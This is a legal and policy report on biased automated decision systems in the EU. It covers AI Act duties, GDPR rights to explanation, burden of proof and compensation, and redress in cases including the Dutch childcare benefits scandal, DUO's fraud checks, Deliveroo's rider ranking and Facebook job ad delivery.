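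The vendor and its customer cannot decide by contract how much bias is lawful. Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk of a system "is judged to be acceptable". The vendor makes that judgement first, but its customer or an authority could reach a different conclusion from the same figures. The vendor and customer can at least agree on when to act. For instance, they could investigate whenever women's selection rate falls below 90% of men's and the monitor shows that chance is an unlikely cause, and suspend the software if they have no explanation after ten working days. Regulators could set a similar threshold for reporting without declaring every smaller gap lawful. A fixed legal limit seems unlikely, because the Court of Justice looks at the context of each case.

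The vendor and the company may also disagree about which measure to use. Laux and Ruschemeier raised this problem about judging whether a reviewer relied too much on software. A vendor might call its software fair because its error rates are the same for men and women. The earlier shortlist of 300 men and 160 women passed that test even though its selection-rate ratio was 0.80, and the company's overseer may reject the vendor's measure. The company has to follow the instructions, but its duty to suspend use also covers risks that arise when it follows them, and equality law applies to an employer whatever its vendor has measured.

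But she cannot make the vendor change the software, and changing it would be risky for the company. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. Removing the deduction for career breaks could count as a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the Act and the vendor did not plan for it in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Before buying the software, the company should therefore ask the vendor to provide a setting that switches the deduction off and to include that setting in its assessment.

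A contract could also help applicants the software has already rejected. Articles 20, 26(5), 73 and 79 do not expressly require anyone to reconsider these applicants. The first 620 applicants included 248 women, and about 15 of the women the software rejected would have made an even-handed shortlist of the same length. If the company keeps the rejected applications and the vendor agrees to rescore them with the corrected software, recruiters could still invite those women while the posts are open.

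## Have affected people obtained redress?

People harmed by biased systems have mostly depended on journalists, lawyers, unions and public authorities to get redress, although a contract can commit a company to reconsidering the people its software rejected. The best-documented European cases arose under equality and data protection law, before the AI Act. In two Dutch cases, the state has promised or paid money to thousands of people, many of whom waited ten years or more.

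### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their childcare benefits back, often tens of thousands of euros. Software helped choose whom to investigate. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a self-learning model used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Officials checked the applications it selected, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why an application had a high score.

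Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childcare agency, did much to expose the scandal. In 2014 she noticed that his clients had stopped receiving benefits and that nobody would explain why. She won her first case in 2015. Utrecht University's *The career of ... Eva González Pérez* recounts that she needed help from an MP, the ombudsman and a whistleblower who made her realise that the judge was seeing only half of the documents. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised its managers that the office had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but the managers did not act.

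The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip about the use of dual nationality in April 2017 but did not finish its report until July 2020. It fined the tax office €2.7 million in December 2021, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021), but none of that money went to parents. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found judges had also failed to protect individuals.

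Compensation was generous when it came. By the end of 2025 the government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, and every parent it recognised as a victim received at least €30,000. The average was €40,400, according to the finance ministry's letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The Dutch senate reported that the total exceeded €1.7 billion and that about 60% of recognised parents received only the minimum (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The average and the total together imply roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

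Parents with larger losses have waited longest. In February 2026, about 9,000 were waiting for a committee that could handle some 900 cases a year, so the last of them would have waited about ten years. The government now steers them towards standard amounts. For parents who accept these, it largely presumes that the demands for repayment caused the family's later problems. Parents who want an individual calculation must show that this link is plausible, and will probably receive less.

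Standard amounts also reach people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without good reason, despite warnings from officials. If they are right, that is nearly half of all the parents recognised as victims. A stricter test would have saved money but made real victims prove again that they had done nothing wrong.

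### Home visits to students

The earlier example of the student audit is based on fraud checks that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, ran between 2012 and 2023. DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and it chose whom to check partly by how near students lived to their parents. It therefore checked students of Turkish and Moroccan descent more often, because they live closer to their parents on average.

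Staff reviewed the system's results by hand before sending inspectors, and this amplified the bias, according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*. Journalists exposed the practice in June 2023. They found that 97% of the students in court cases against DUO had a migration background, Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation* reports. That figure was a strong reason to investigate, but it could not establish on its own how DUO selected people, because students who go to court may differ from those who accept a fine. DUO had also been losing a quarter of these cases. Erasmus Magazine's *House of Representatives* adds that nobody had acted on earlier signs of a problem.

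The minister stopped the risk model at once and commissioned an outside investigation. The first investigators had no data on students' migration background, but the national statistics office later linked its records to DUO's. The analysis showed that students with a non-European migration background became overrepresented at several steps of the process. The education ministry told parliament that the distortion seemed even stronger than it had thought (Ministerie van OCW (2024)).

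The government repaid students after a court ruled on 29 October 2024 that the indirect discrimination had made DUO's evidence unlawful. It decided to reverse all fines and repayment demands since 2012, without requiring each student to show that they had lived away from home. It set aside €61 million, including €47 million for about 10,000 students, an average of about €4,700 each.

In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for the harm itself. The scheme in Ministerie van OCW (2026) offers the following.

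| Group | Number of students | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit and a fine or repayment demand | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus statutory interest, or an individual assessment |
| Home visit only | About 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited during trials in 2009–2012 | At most 4,000 | One of the above, if they come forward |

Students in the first two groups do not have to apply. Those who choose an individual assessment permanently lose the standard offer and may receive less, so the government is paying for independent legal support. DUO will handle the claims itself, although students have questioned whether it can be objective.

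The scheme is expected to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. The state will also spend €14 million on administering the repayments, which brings administration to about €54 million of the €141 million total for the two operations. Repayments began in September 2025 with the simplest files and should end in 2028, so some students fined in 2012 could wait 16 years for their money. The last individual assessments may take until 2030.

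### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Three unions of the Italian confederation CGIL obtained a judgment against Deliveroo much faster. The company's software ranked food couriers in Italy by how reliably they turned up for booked sessions and how often they worked at peak times. Couriers with the best scores could book the coming week's sessions on Monday at 11 a.m., while others had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m. and choose from what was left. Couriers who cancelled less than 24 hours before a session lost points whatever the reason, including illness or a strike.

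The unions sued in 2019, and the Bologna court ruled for them on 31 December 2020. It found indirect discrimination against riders who took part in strikes. Italian courts treat union membership as a form of personal belief, which equality law protects. Deliveroo made exceptions for technical faults in its platform, among other things, and the court inferred that it could have chosen to consider other reasons too. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling, but awarded nothing to individual riders. Deliveroo had dropped the ranking shortly before the ruling.

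The unions did not need to inspect the software, because riders knew the booking rules and could see how a late cancellation affected their scores. The applicant who scores 54 because of a career break has no such rule to show a court.

### Job advertisements on Facebook

Some people cannot know that they lost an opportunity, because they never saw it. The campaign group Global Witness tested how Facebook delivers job advertisements by buying some without targeting either sex. Meta's software still showed advertisements for typically female jobs, such as receptionist, mostly to women, and those for mechanics mostly to men. Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights organisation complained in June 2023.

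In February 2025 the Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, found that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex and said it should adapt its algorithm. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. These decisions do not bind Meta as a court judgment would, and nobody received compensation. They still matter because anyone with a small advertising budget can repeat the test, and the equality bodies accepted its results as evidence even though nobody could name a particular woman who had missed a particular job. The AI Act lists software that places targeted job advertisements in Annex III, so the high-risk rules may eventually apply to such systems too.

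### When a score is the decision

People who suspect an unfair decision can use Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

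For a long time companies could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign the decision letter. In *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court of Justice made this harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored someone whose loan application a lender then rejected. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that the lender decided. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, which it could not give because the agency held the necessary information.

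AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) summarises the test as whether the automated part plays a determining role in the final decision. The Court did not set a percentage. If a loan officer confirms 98 of every 100 rejections, the score probably falls within Article 22. But if reviewers follow software only slightly more often than not, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, an employer could argue that the software did not determine the decisions, even though it changed which sex the reviewers favoured. Article 22 is therefore poorly suited to biased software that has only a weak influence on reviewers, and applicants affected by such software would depend on Article 86 of the AI Act for an explanation.

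The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has also applied the article to risk selection by public bodies. Its advice is that, without a specific legal basis, an agency may select people automatically only if it has examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and keeps checking periodically. The Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, still did not fully meet that standard years after the childcare scandal. In a letter, it acknowledged the authority's concern that it had no structural, periodic check for discriminatory processing.

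### What an explanation must contain

The GDPR also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the credit agency owed her a better explanation, but she still did not have one when the case reached the Court.

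The Court required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula is not enough, because few people could understand it, but the company does not have to describe every step of the calculation. It may be enough to tell her how much a different value in her data would have changed the outcome. The loan applicant, for instance, would learn that she would have passed without the 14 months of reduced income.

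A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Like an explanation under Article 86, such an answer will rarely expose bias that works through many small proxies.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider data law reform. The new wording would let a company rely on contractual necessity to justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise text from the Council of the EU left the change out, and the Council was discussing a second compromise in April 2026. The existing wording applies unless the Council and the Parliament agree to change it.

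### Shifting the burden of proof

An explanation alone does not establish discrimination. Under the equality directives, the claimant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination (a prima facie case). The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, because the employer usually has the evidence.

Claimants can find it hard to reach the point at which the burden of proof shifts. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in Germany, applied twice for a job as a software developer, and the company rejected her both times without an interview. She had the qualifications but knew nothing about the person it hired. In *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

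An older judgment, *Danfoss* (1989), may be more useful against algorithms. Employees in that case could not tell how their employer calculated individual pay supplements. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women show that they earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system is not discriminatory. A court could apply the same reasoning to hiring software, but an applicant would still need the company's selection rates, which she cannot see.

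In the childcare scandal, a few dozen parents complained of discrimination to the College, an equality body, which collected the figures for them. It first investigated the whole group and found that people of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be treated as potential fraudsters, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. In its response to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government acknowledged that the tax authorities would now have to disprove discrimination in each case.

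Parents sought redress from the College, which had published six decisions by late 2024. In each, it found indirect but not direct discrimination on grounds of race. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2024) that it would go on defending each case on its merits, and that parents did not need a finding of discrimination for the amount of their compensation to be set. This spared most parents a second procedure, but a payment of €30,000 does not show whether the tax office discriminated against the person who received it.

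Access to documents has remained a problem even here. Leiden University (2026) reported in January that the state was still withholding files from parents with compensation claims. Professor Schuurmans, a legal scholar there, knew of no other government body that "withholds documents so structurally". DUO's case shows a further obstacle. Its files did not contain the migration data eventually used to measure the bias, so even a claimant with access to every document might have been unable to measure it.

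### Where compensation can come from

The AI Act gives affected people no right to compensation, so they have to use other laws.

| Law | What it can compensate | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 82 | Financial loss and non-material harm, such as distress | A breach of the GDPR, actual damage and a causal link |
| Equality law | Lost earnings and non-material harm, as national law provides | Facts that suggest discrimination, after which the burden shifts |
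| New Product Liability Directive | Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of private data | A defective product, damage and a causal link |

A compensation claim under the GDPR does not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone is not enough. *Quirin Privatbank* (2025) concerned a bank that sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person. The Court accepted that feelings such as worry or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves them and shows that the breach caused them. Such claims may bring modest sums. They also require a data protection breach, and an employer can use biased software while processing data lawfully in most respects.

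Equality law fits the harm better. For sex discrimination in employment, EU law requires real and effective compensation, which member states generally may not cap. They may cap it for an applicant if the employer proves that she would not have got the job even without discrimination. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997) the Court accepted a limit of three months' salary in such cases. This exception matters when software screens large numbers of people. If the logistics company wrongly left 20 women off a shortlist for five posts, it could argue that most of them lost the chance of an interview and not a salary. It might find this hard to prove, since it never interviewed them.

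The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. It makes evidence easier to obtain, and courts may presume a defect or a causal link in technically complex cases. But according to its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability. Under the directive, a woman can claim for her injury if diagnostic software that works worse for women misses her tumour, but she cannot claim for a lost job, even from the vendor, if hiring software rejects her because of a career break.

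The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have covered more. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a company's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. For discrimination claims, the loss of the disclosure power matters more than the loss of the presumption. Equality law already shifts the burden of proof, but a rejected applicant needs evidence before it shifts.

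### Who found the bias

| Case | Who exposed it | What those running the system had done |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits | A lawyer, with a whistleblower, an MP and the ombudsman | Officials checked the selected files; managers ignored a lawyer's warning |
| Student grants | Journalists who examined court cases | Staff reviewed the selection by hand and amplified the bias |
| Deliveroo | Unions and riders | The company knew its own rules and defended them |
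| Facebook job advertisements | A campaign group that placed test advertisements | Meta did not convince the equality bodies that its system was fair |

Neither reviewers nor the organisations' own monitoring exposed the bias in any of these cases. Authorities mostly became involved later, when they confirmed a suspicion and measured the extent of the bias. Their work was important because it led to a presumption of discrimination where there had been only a few dozen complaints, and to a repayment scheme for 10,000 people after a newspaper story.

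We cannot calculate from these cases how often each kind of check works, because successful internal checks rarely leave a public record. If a recruiter corrects a biased score or an analyst has a vendor remove a deduction, nobody sues and no journalist hears of it. Amsterdam's welfare pilot is an exception, since the city found the bias itself and stopped before adopting the system. The cases do show that a biased system can run for a decade while people review its output. They also show that outsiders needed something visible to start from, whether an unexplained stop in payments, a pattern in court files, a published booking rule or an advertisement they had placed themselves.

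The Dutch government and its advisers disagree about whether data-driven profiling should continue. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination concluded that intervening afterwards is not enough and advised public bodies to stop such profiling, as Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports. DUO has selected students for checks at random since June 2023, which treats every group alike. But the education ministry is preparing a new risk model meant to be effective without discriminating, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026). The ministry does not yet have enough reliable data to validate one, partly because the records of past checks come from the system that discriminated.
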